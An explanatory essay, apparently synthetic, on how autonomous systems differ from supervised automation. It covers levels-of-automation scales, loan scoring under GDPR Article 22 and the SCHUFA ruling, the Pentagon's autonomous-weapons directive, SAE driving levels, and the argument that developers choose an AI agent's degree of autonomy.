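# Autonomous Systems, Supervised Automation and the Design of Reduced Human Control

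## The basic terms of automation, supervision and autonomy

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that works without needing a person to make decisions, approve its output or monitor it. In supervised automation, a machine performs the task while a person approves its output, monitors it, or can take over in time to change the result. Engineers studied this distinction in the 1970s for remote-controlled undersea vehicles, and later for aircraft. It now matters for software that grants credit or sorts job applicants, because critics blame the loss of human control for disrupting professions and for discrimination that nobody can see or explain.

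A bank can use a program that reads a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history and calculates a score estimating how likely the applicant is to repay. The bank can use this program in three ways. In the first, a loan officer reads the score along with the rest of the file, talks to the applicant and decides. In the second, the program decides whether to grant or refuse the loan, but the decision takes effect only when an officer approves it. In the third, the program decides, sends the letter and pays out the money if the loan is granted, without any employee opening the file.

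The bank could use the same program in all three cases, with the same capability (what it is able to do), and change only the arrangements around it. Autonomy is the extent to which designers have set a system up to operate without human involvement, and here it rises from the first arrangement to the third. A system's autonomy need not match its capability. A thermostat has almost no capability but runs a house's heating alone for years, while a very capable program may only advise an officer.

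All three arrangements involve automation. In *Automation*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan applies the word to everything that computers and machines can do for people faster, more accurately or more efficiently than people could themselves. The glossary of the German digital research institute bidt distinguishes "automated", which describes an activity that a machine has taken over from a person, from "autonomous", which concerns independence from human control and supervision. Credit scoring can therefore be called automated whether or not an officer supervises it.

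Engineers describe the officer's position by reference to a loop. A control loop is a cycle in which a device measures something, compares it with a target, acts, and measures again, as the thermostat does. A person is in the loop if each decision needs some act of theirs, which is true both of the officer who reads the score and of the officer who approves the program's decision. A person is on the loop if the system runs by itself while they watch and may intervene. The bank would have this if a supervisor saw each decision on a screen and could stop the letter. When the program handles everything and no employee takes part, people are out of the loop. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) has a scale for statistical software that follows nearly the same steps: the person approves or changes the system's proposal before it runs, then the system runs while the person can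 interrupt at any time, and at the top the person has no place in the loop. (Laws draw these lines in their own ways.)

Supervisory control is the older engineering term for much of the range between manual work and full autonomy. A person gives a computer a goal or a short program, the computer runs its own control loop for a while, and the person reads the results and steps in when something needs to change. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed this kind of control for teleoperators, which are vehicles and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. Researchers at MIT were then building an arm that could take a nut off a bolt. The operator guided the arm to the nut, recorded the position, set the force of the grip, and recorded a half turn followed by a short pull. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut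 was still on the thread, so the arm moved back, let go and began another turn. Otherwise the nut was free and the routine ended. The arm worked alone for short stretches, but the operator had chosen the task and the steps, and could interrupt at any moment by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick. A credit manager who sets the minimum score on Monday and studies the default figures on Friday supervises a lending program in a similar sense, though at a much greater distance from any single applicant.

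An AI agent differs from both the arm and the scoring program because nobody has specified its steps in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt as it works through multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment, for instance by creating files or delegating work to other agents. The definition ends with the condition "with little to no human oversight", which is awkward because whether software counts as an agent then depends on its user's procedures. An agent that writes to an applicant for a missing payslip, checks it with the employer and draws up the contract is the same software whether or not an officer must sign before any money moves. It seems better to call a system an agent because it has tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages,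 and to describe the oversight separately.

### Ten levels and four functions

Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a scale of ten levels, which is still the best-known attempt to rank degrees of automation. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was a response to the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. The table paraphrases the version that Shneiderman (2020) reprints in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He criticizes the scale on the ground that more automation need not mean less human control. The right-hand column applies each level to the loan.

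| Level | What the computer does | The loan application |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer works from the papers alone |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | The program lists every loan the bank offers |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists those that suit the applicant's income |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends a refusal |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The refusal goes out once the officer signs |
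| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The refusal goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | The refusal goes out and the officer gets a copy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person on request | The officer can look the case up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person if the computer so decides | The officer hears only of cases the program flags |
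| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to any person | No officer hears of the case |

The most important changes come at levels 5, 6 and 7, and they are easiest to see when the officer is off sick. At level 5 the application waits, because the officer's signature is an approval gate, a point at which the system stops until a person agrees. At level 6 the program sends the refusal at five o'clock unless the officer objects, so the refusal goes out anyway. At level 7 the program sends the letter before anyone at the bank can object, and a person can only repair what it has done. How much a repair can achieve depends on the act, since a bank can withdraw a refusal and apologise but may never recover money that it has paid to a fraudster.

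A veto is also useful only if there is enough time to use it. In *Automation as alien*, Sheridan (2014) considers air traffic control, where automation might watch for possible collisions and alert a controller only when one threatens. Sheridan asks whether the controller would have time to drop another task, look at the situation, understand it, decide, and get a message to the aircraft. The loan officer has a similar problem. With four hundred refusals in the queue and an hour left, the officer has nine seconds for each.

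Not every scale of automation has ten levels. Sheridan's own 2014 table has nine, because it omits the level at which the computer chooses whether to inform anyone. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which surveys software that helps people explore data, starts from the ten levels but found only five of them in its field. At the highest of these, the system acts and then informs the user. One system in the survey, which sorts documents into topics, has an approval gate in a setting where little can go wrong. The program proposes merging or splitting a set of documents, gives the user some time to accept or decline, and starts the change when the user clicks "accept".

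More seriously, a single number for the level of automation does not show which stages of the work involve a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system may automate each to a different degree.

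In the loan case, acquiring information means fetching the credit file and bank statements, and analysis turns them into a score. A person or a machine then decides whether to grant the loan, and action covers the letter and the payment. A bank whose officer decides with the help of a score may have automated everything except the choice, which puts it high on acquisition, analysis and action but low on decision. With the undersea arm, the operator looked, judged and picked the nut, and the machine took over mainly for the action. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) similarly describes the bottom of the original scale as a person doing the whole job up to the point where the computer implements the decision. A system can therefore rank lowest on a scale of decision-making and still act automatically once someone has decided.

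This matters for judging how much control an officer has. An officer who is free to grant or refuse an application, but sees only a score that the program calculated from records it selected, controls one of the four functions. Parasuraman and colleagues also observe that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and may give the operator new coordination work. The officer who used to interview applicants now spends the day comparing files with scores, which takes different skills.

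### Written rules and learned rules

None of these terms specifies how the program arrives at its answer. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes three forms of automation by where the rules come from. In the simplest, people write the rules and programmers translate them into software. A government agency does this when it puts its existing benefits policy into a program, and a bank does it when its program refuses everyone whose debts exceed a fixed share of income. Anyone with access to the rule can read it and argue that the share is too low.

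A program that learns from examples gets its rule another way. The bank gives it the records of past borrowers, including whether each of them repaid. In a simple version the score is a weighted sum:

score = (a × income) − (b × debt) − (c × missed payments)

The computer starts with arbitrary values for the weights a, b and c, scores the old borrowers, compares the results with what those borrowers did, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. It repeats this until the errors stop shrinking, then applies the resulting weights to new applicants. People at the bank still choose the records, the outcome to predict and the score below which the bank refuses a loan, but the computer derives the weights from the data. In larger models, with thousands or millions of weights, no single weight has a meaning that an officer could explain to an applicant.

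The choice of what to predict makes a large difference. If the bank trains the program on its officers' past decisions instead of on repayments, the program learns to reproduce both their sound judgement and their bad habits. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat this as a distinct form of automation, and their example is software that grades essays by imitating human graders. Training on repayments avoids this imitation but leaves a gap in the data, because the bank knows much less about the people it turned away than about its borrowers.

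Written rules fail differently, usually because their writers did not foresee a particular case. Barocas and colleagues describe an example from a system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-funded caregiver. The form included a question about foot problems. One assessor visited an applicant who was an amputee and, for that reason, entered that there were none. The assessor could see the amputation, but the form had no field for it.

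Whether a system learns is separate from how autonomous it is, though a good deal of writing about AI conflates the two. Software that rejects every job applicant without a required qualification follows a written rule and may involve no person at all, while a learned score may only advise an officer. Barocas and colleagues observe that in lending and policing, people can apply learned rules by hand, since the computer has automated the making of the rule.

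### The claim about reduced intervention

*Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) is a widely circulated, book-length set of recommendations from contributors to an initiative of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also publishes technical standards. The contributors do not necessarily speak for the institute. The statement of purpose begins by describing autonomous and intelligent systems as "specifically designed to reduce the necessity for human intervention" in daily life. It then mentions hopes, such as better planning and less waste, and raises concerns that critics share about privacy, discrimination, loss of skills, adverse economic impacts, the security of critical infrastructure and the long-term well-being of society.

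Only the phrase "In so doing" connects the design aim to the concerns. The passage lists the harms without showing how reduced intervention causes any of them. An introduction doesn't have to show this, but a reader could easily mistake the sequence for an explanation. The recommendations that follow point to more than one cause. IEEE's contributors want governments and industry to identify decisions that should never be delegated to such systems, and to adopt rules that keep those decisions under effective human control. That remedy makes sense if the harm comes from the absence of a person. They also want the basis of every decision to be discoverable, which addresses a fault that a system can have even with an officer present.

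Removing the loan officer could plausibly cause harm in at least one way. As Barocas and colleagues point out, an applicant can tell a loan officer about a mistake in the credit file, while an automated process may offer no equivalent chance. How much such effects contribute to disrupted professions and hidden discrimination is an empirical question, and the evidence has to separate harm caused by the score from harm caused by removing the officer. Suppose the score rates people from one district lower than their repayment record warrants. If the officer approves whatever the program proposes, those people are refused loans with or without the officer, and the fault lies in the score. If the officer would have caught many of the errors, removing the officer did real harm. Effects on employment need a similar distinction, because a bank whose officers process three times as many applications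 with a score on the screen may need fewer officers, even though a person still makes every decision.

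## What separates an autonomous system from supervised automation

Engineers, lawyers and software companies use at least three criteria for calling a system autonomous, and a machine can meet one while failing another. Suppose a loan officer signs every refusal the bank's program proposes without opening the file. An economist and a lawyer for a rejected applicant could agree on these facts but classify the program differently. The economist may call it supervised because an employee must spend time on each refusal before it goes out, while the lawyer may call it autonomous because that time made no difference to the decision.

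### Three criteria

The method criterion concerns how the system decides. A system is merely automated if it applies fixed rules in a closed world, where its designers have listed every possible situation in advance. It is autonomous if it chooses its own means to a goal in an open world, where no such list is possible. AI researchers have long used the word in something like this sense. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe an old contrast between reactive designs, which match each stimulus to a ready-made response, and deliberative designs, which reason from an internal picture of their surroundings. Critics objected that a reactive system can act only in situations that somebody has fully considered beforehand. Lassiter and Bent also quote Anthropic's definition of agents as "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool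 usage", which belongs to the same tradition.

This criterion misclassifies systems in both directions. A landmine is not autonomous by this criterion, because it follows a fixed rule and explodes under enough pressure, yet no person decides whom it kills. A coding agent that asks permission before every command would count as autonomous because it chooses its own means in an open world, even though its user controls each step.

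The necessity criterion concerns only whether the process needs a person. A system is autonomous over a stretch of work if no step waits for a human act between the moment someone starts it and the moment the result takes effect. The U.S. Department of Defense is the criterion's most prominent defender. OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which Lassiter and Bent set beside Anthropic's, suggests a similar view. The answer depends on where the stretch begins and ends, because a washing machine is autonomous from the press of the button to the last spin but needs a person before and after. The officer who signs without reading is a more serious counterexample. The letter waits for a human act, so the bank's program counts as supervised, and any organization can make its system count as supervised by hiring someone to click "approve".

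Under the intervention criterion, a system is supervised if some person has the information, authority and time to change the outcome before it is too late, and autonomous if nobody does. European data protection authorities defend a version of this. The criterion sensibly classes the bank's program as autonomous when the hurried officer has nine seconds for each refusal and cannot check anything. But it also classes a thermostat as supervised, because anyone in the house can turn the dial long before the rooms become dangerously cold, though nobody there may have thought about the heating for years. And the same bank program could be supervised on a quiet Monday and autonomous at the end of the month, when the queue is long. The criterion is therefore a poor way to classify a product, although it describes the applicant's position accurately.

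### Weapons: who selects the target

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, contains the most exact of the official definitions. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. This definition applies the necessity criterion to a fixed stretch of operation, from activation to attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department dropped the word "human" before "operator" when it revised the 2012 version. The change seems to make no substantive difference, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

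A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may do nearly everything else by itself, including finding and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking the chosen ones, timing the shot and steering itself in. The department therefore cares mainly about the decision, one of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

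Much then depends on what an operator has to select. The directive allows a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but excludes a general class, such as one model of tank. Without that limit, an operator could select every tank of a given model in a country, and the weapon would in effect choose the targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that the limit does not settle. A brigade launches a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful whether the operator selected those targets.

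Operator-supervised weapons are a class of autonomous weapon. They select and attack targets by themselves, but an operator can step in and end the engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. The department uses the necessity criterion to classify a weapon as autonomous and the intervention criterion to decide how much scrutiny it needs. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The department waives this review for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people. The exemption is a little odd, because an operator has the least time to intervene during a sudden attack.

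None of this requires the armed forces to keep a person in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite such a requirement although it does not exist. The directive does require every weapon it covers to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment in advance, by choosing when and where to release a weapon, and then take no further part.

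Whether a drone is autonomous can also depend on how an army uses it. Just Security reports that the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must make the final call to attack or abort, which makes it semi-autonomous in use. Under the directive, a weapon is exempt from senior review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode intended for autonomous attack, so having such a mode can be enough to require approval, even if nobody has used it.

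An outside observer may be unable to tell whether a weapon was operating autonomously or under human supervision. A 2021 United Nations report on the war in Libya, which Just Security discusses, described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to any operator. Some analysts inferred that the drones had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and maintains that a human operator performs such strikes.

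The directive has a gap when the operator's choice is only a formality. Software may point out potential targets, and the weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects among them. An operator who accepts every suggestion satisfies that definition, much as the loan officer's signature satisfies the necessity criterion. Only the directive's general requirement for human judgment guards against this. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system, which would bring the targeting software inside the definition. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

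### Driving: who deals with failure

SAE International, an engineering body whose standards carmakers use worldwide, sorts driving features into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018). Its main term, the dynamic driving task, covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination.

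At level 0 a person performs the whole task. A level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a level 2 feature handles both while the driver supervises and does the rest. At level 3 the system performs the entire driving task under certain conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway, but a user must stay ready to take over if alerted. A level 4 system needs no such user under the conditions it is designed for, and a level 5 system can drive anywhere, and in any conditions, that a human driver could.

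The step from level 3 to level 4 depends on the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle. The fallback is either to keep driving or to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", typically a safe stop. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate abilities because a system may drive well but be unable to handle its own faults. Some level 3 features can pull over unaided when there is a clear hard shoulder, but they remain at level 3 because they need the user when there isn't one. In effect, the standard applies the necessity criterion to the moments in a trip when the system fails or reaches its limits, while the Pentagon applies it to one particular act.

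SAE's levels depend on how a system is designed, not on how people behave on the road. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, according to SAE, "even while s/he is neglecting it". This is reasonable for engineers, who have to design for a role before they know who will fill it. But it means that a level is no evidence of actual supervision, just as a bank officer's job description is no evidence that the officer reads the files.

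Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), SAE's own magazine, reports that SAE's engineers have treated "autonomous" as a deprecated term from the start because it suggests a machine that governs itself. A second objection is that the word properly means self-sufficient, while many automated cars depend on data or cooperation from outside. "Driverless vehicle" is also a problem because people misuse it for cars that need a driver for part of the trip. SAE International's 2021 edition, developed jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), added terms for people who help a car from a distance, which matter for the driverless taxis discussed below.

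### Two general definitions of autonomy in AI

ISO/IEC 22989, an international vocabulary of AI from 2022, takes the method criterion further than any other definition. It defines an automated system as one that functions without human intervention under specified conditions. It reserves "autonomous" for a system that can change its own goals or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. On its seven-level scale, a machine that performs its entire mission unaided reaches only the sixth level, full automation. A driverless taxi that could go anywhere at any hour would still count as fully automated, because it would still be doing taxi work. Most buyers would regard autonomy in this sense as a fault. The definition is consistent and guards against loose use of the word in marketing, but nearly every practical dispute about human control then concerns systems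 below the level of autonomy.

The EU's AI Act has the opposite effect. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The preamble describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. In guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, the European Commission read this as excluding only systems that work entirely under manual control. Under this reading, a system is independent enough to meet the autonomy requirement if it produces a recommendation that nobody specified exactly, even when a person types in the data.

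This is the necessity criterion with a very low threshold. The advisory score on the officer's screen and the program that pays out loans at night both meet it, so the autonomy element of the Act's definition cannot distinguish them. The definition separates systems mainly by the word "infers", which belongs to the method criterion, and the preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. (The Act's human oversight duties, in Article 14, are separate and apply to high-risk systems.) The amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 left this definition unchanged.

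### Supervision that exists only on paper

Data protection law has had to deal more directly with nominal supervision, in which a person formally decides but does not in practice alter the outcome, as when an officer signs whatever they receive. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

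In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would have brought back the necessity criterion and let a single signature take a decision outside the article. A company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a computer's output without any real influence on the result, the decision remains solely automated. The authorities thus adopted the intervention criterion, under which it matters whether anyone could have changed the result rather than whether anyone acted.

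The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculated a score for her. When she asked SCHUFA about the score, it told her the score and the general principles of the calculation but withheld the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA could argue that the lender had made the decision, but the lender did not know how the score was calculated. She might therefore have found nobody who both counted as the decision-maker and could explain the decision.

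The Court closed this gap by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision by the agency if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a loan.

The ruling is easiest to defend when the lender only compares a score with a cut-off. It is harder to apply when an officer reads the file, telephones the applicant and still gives the score great weight. The lender's decision then involves real human judgment, yet the agency's score may still count as a solely automated decision. The agency cannot control how much weight each lender gives its score, so its legal position depends partly on other companies' practices. The Court accepted this drawback because the narrower reading would have left scoring outside the article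 whenever two firms divided the work between them. It did not specify how much weight a lender must give a score to meet the "strongly" standard.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which organizations may make solely automated decisions. The proposal would also let a company rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the same decision. It keeps the word "solely", so the problem of nominal supervision would remain.

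Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act also lets British organizations make solely automated decisions much more freely than before if the decisions do not rest on sensitive data such as health records. The organizations must still inform the person affected and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

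Proving that involvement is meaningful is harder than defining it, and how often the officer disagrees with the program is a poor measure. Suppose the program proposes 1,000 refusals, of which 20 are mistakes. One officer reads the files, overturns 15 of the 20 mistakes and confirms everything else. Another officer overturns 15 refusals at random to avoid seeming to approve everything automatically. On average, that corrects 0.3 mistakes and grants almost 15 loans that the bank should have refused. Both officers agree with the program in 98.5 per cent of cases, so an auditor who counts disagreements cannot tell them apart. The bank would learn more by adding files with deliberate errors to the queue and counting how many each officer catches.

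### Six hard cases

The table applies the criteria to systems on which people's intuitions differ.

| System | How does it decide? | Must a person act? | Can a person change the result in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Automated: one fixed rule | Autonomous: it runs for years alone | Supervised while someone is at home |
| Landmine | Automated: a fixed trigger | Autonomous once someone has armed it | Autonomous: nobody can stop the blast |
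| Aircraft autopilot in cruise | Automated: it holds values that the pilots set | Autonomous between instructions, supervised over the whole flight | Supervised: the pilots can disconnect it |
| Driverless taxi with remote assistance | Autonomous within its service area | Autonomous for driving and for a safe stop; it may need advice to continue | Autonomous in an emergency, supervised for slower choices |
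| Coding agent with approvals switched off | Autonomous: it chooses its own steps | Autonomous until it finishes the task | Supervised for drafts, autonomous for acts that nobody can undo |
| Credit score that the officer always follows | Automated: the same weights for everyone | Supervised: the letter waits for a signature | Supervised only if the officer really reviews the file |

The answer for the thermostat is different in each column. This does little harm, because nobody's rights depend on it, but the landmine shows why the choice of criterion can matter. It is the simplest machine in the table and the one people control least once they have set it. The Pentagon's definition seems to include it, at least if a mine selects a target when someone steps on it. The department avoids the argument by excluding mines from the directive by name.

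An autopilot in cruise holds the altitude and heading that the pilots have chosen. It can do so for hours without human action, but the pilots must take over if it disconnects. They are the fallback, like the user of a level 3 car, and they normally have more time to respond than a driver in traffic. The word "autopilot" therefore suits supervised automation well, though car buyers may understand it differently.

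#### The taxi and its distant helper

It can be unclear whether a person who helps a driverless taxi from far away counts as its supervisor. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) discusses a car that cannot manage a passing manoeuvre by itself and signals an employee in the fleet's operations centre. If the employee steers the car past the obstacle with cameras and a joystick, the magazine calls this remote driving and places the car at level 3. If the employee only sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre, it is remote assistance and the car is at level 4, though the passengers might not notice the difference.

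Other bodies draw a similar boundary. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium that publishes advice on automated vehicles, describes remote assistance as guidance without direct control. If circumstances exceed what the car can handle, the car itself must reach a minimal risk condition. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. A remote assistant can therefore get a stranded taxi moving again and influence where it goes, but the car has to brake by itself if a child runs into the road.

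SAE includes the planning of manoeuvres in the driving task, so an assistant who tells the car to cross the centre line and go around a parked lorry appears to be doing part of that task. The same problem arises in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which belongs to the United Nations work on vehicle rules. A proposed revision concerns cases in which the system needs support with tactical functions, which include manoeuvre planning, "while continuing to perform the entire dynamic driving task". The text it would replace recorded that the working group had not agreed on definitions. The assistant can reasonably be said to offer a plan, while the car still watches the traffic and works out how and when to move, as long as the car can refuse bad advice. An assistant without a joystick would still be driving if the car would obey an instruction to drive into an oncoming bus.

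#### The coding agent and the officer

With approvals switched off, a coding agent reads files, writes code, runs commands and corrects its own errors until it marks the task complete. Whether it is still supervised depends on whether someone can review its work before it takes effect. If the agent edits a separate copy of the program and a programmer reviews the changes before they reach customers, a person still approves the work, but at the end of the task instead of at every step. If the agent can delete a live database or send emails, some of its actions take effect before anyone can review them.

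Users do not always know which position they are in. Lassiter and Bent report a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. These participants also hesitated to give the agent instructions because they could not tell how much it would do in response, a behaviour the researchers called "prompt gambling". Such users may have the authority and time to intervene but not know that they need to.

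An officer who always follows the score may still be supervising the program, if they check each file and happen to find no mistakes. Another officer may follow it to avoid the extra paperwork of disagreeing, or because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even against other evidence. Their records would look identical unless the program made a mistake that was visible in the file. The intervention criterion is therefore based on what a person could do about an error, not how often they have done it.

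### Degrees and thresholds

For economic questions the necessity criterion does most of the work, because an employer pays for the time of people whom the process needs. An officer who signs without reading is useless to the applicant but still costs a salary. The criterion becomes more informative as a quantity than as a yes or no. If each taxi asks for help h times an hour and each request takes m minutes, one remote assistant can serve at most

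number of taxis = 60 ÷ (h × m)

If each request takes two minutes, one assistant can serve three taxis that each make ten requests an hour. If each taxi makes only one request an hour, the assistant can serve thirty, or somewhat fewer in practice because requests will sometimes arrive together. The taxis in both fleets drive without human help for most of the hour, but the first fleet needs ten times as many assistants for the same number of cars.

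Legal questions more often depend on the intervention criterion. A court that has to assign responsibility, or decide whether an applicant received a fair hearing, wants to know whether somebody could have changed the result. The necessity criterion is still useful as a first filter, since it is easy to check whether a process waited for a signature. The method criterion is less useful for either purpose and helps mainly with testing. An engineer can try every input to a simple thermostat before selling it, but nobody can do this with an agent that works in an open world.

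Most of what separates supervised automation from autonomy therefore varies by degree. The minutes available for a veto can shrink, the officer's pile of files can grow, and a company can hand one function after another to the machine. At a few points, though, a small change in design has a large effect. An approval gate either stops the process or does not. A payment to a fraudster or the launch of a weapon may be impossible to undo a second later. If a taxi needs someone on board as the fallback in even one situation, the company has to employ a driver for every car, however rarely that driver touches the wheel. Once the car can handle that situation too, the company no longer needs the drivers, and SAE International notes that the designers may then leave out the steering wheel and pedals.

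## Human control as something designers set

A company that removes the steering wheel from its taxis makes a choice that the car's abilities allow but do not require. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that the same is true of AI agents, whose developers decide how autonomous they will be.

They first define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act independently of its user. Developers can keep the agent's capability, which comes from its model and tools, and its working environment the same while giving the user very different roles, from doing most of the work to only watching. Because the role determines how involved the user is, capability and environment alone do not settle how autonomous the agent is, so developers have to choose its level of autonomy.

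This conclusion is easier to reach than it looks because the definition counts independence as autonomy only when it is designed. The argument depends mostly on the premise about roles, which Feng and colleagues support by describing five versions of one agent. The independence they claim between autonomy and capability also holds better in one direction than the other. Developers can make any capable agent ask for permission, but a weak agent left alone will succeed only at simple, well-defined tasks. Capability therefore limits how much autonomy is useful, but developers don't have to give a capable agent any.

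### Five roles on one research task

The agent in the example shares an ordinary computer with its user. It can operate the computer through the screen, browse the web, run code and write documents. In every version of the example, the user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

At level 1 the user is an operator. They decide to read reports first and look for data afterwards. The agent suggests search terms when they open a search engine, summarizes a report at the press of a button and completes lines of code while they draw a chart. It carries out nothing unless the user requests or approves it. Feng and colleagues place products such as Microsoft Copilot at this level.

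At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly, perhaps leaving the reading to the agent and keeping the data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent reports this and the user decides whether to skip the article. The user can change anything the agent has written and take over its work at any time, for instance if it keeps repeating the same search or has invented references.

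At level 3 the user is a consultant. They may be unable to take over or edit the agent's output, so they have to get what they want by sending messages. They can comment on the agent's findings, pause it, have it redo a step, or ask it to drop the data analysis from its plan. The agent also asks for their advice, for example on which parts of the literature deserve a closer look.

The level 4 agent displays its plan but does not ask for comments. Its user is an approver, who can list in advance the actions that need approval. Otherwise, the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. It asks for a password when it reaches a login page. If the user won't supply the access key for an analysis tool, the agent works without the tool. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual document in bullet points, and the user can choose another format instead.

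At level 5, the user is an observer who can read a log of the agent's activity and shut the agent down with an emergency switch. The agent chooses its own questions, datasets and methods, works around obstacles and delivers a finished report.

Users give up a different kind of control at each step. They can lose the ability to take over when moving from level 2 to level 3, and they lose most of their say in the plan when moving to level 4. At level 5 they can stop the agent but not redirect it, and how useful that is depends on the task. An observer who stops a research agent halfway loses a report, but stopping an agent halfway through a company's payroll leaves half the staff unpaid.

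A less obvious weakness of Level 4 is that the agent judges which actions, beyond those the user listed beforehand, are consequential enough to need approval. Feng and colleagues leave open how it could do this reliably, and the user cannot refuse an action that the agent never submits for approval.

The scale also allows the user to be another AI. If a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent and checks each step of its work, the specialist has low autonomy, even if no person is watching either program. The scale therefore measures human control only when the user is a person.

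### Agency and a test for autonomy

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. In practice, an agent's agency depends largely on its tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has the reverse.

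Designers can limit what an agent is able to do at all, or only what it can do without human approval. A bank, for example, could remove its lending agent's access to the payment system or require an officer to approve each payment. A tired officer may drift into approving every payment, but an agent without access to the payment system cannot make a payment even with approval.

To measure autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI can help the agent with a set of tasks. The evaluators set a pass mark and first run the agent alone. If it passes, they rate it at level 5. If it fails, the helper approves or rejects its actions, as at level 4. If it still fails, the helper gives advice in later rounds and then shares the work. The evaluators assign the level at which the agent first passes. An outside body could use such tests to issue certificates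 stating the highest level at which an agent operates. Developers would have to renew a certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment.

This test does not fit the argument very well. Suppose the pass mark is 90 per cent, and an agent completes 70 per cent of the tasks alone, 82 per cent with approvals and 93 per cent with advice, so the evaluators rate it at level 3. If the developers then install a better model that completes 92 per cent alone, the rating rises to level 5, although nobody has changed the user's role. The test mostly measures the agent's capability, through how much help it needs. It detects an approval gate only if the agent cannot get past the gate without a person.

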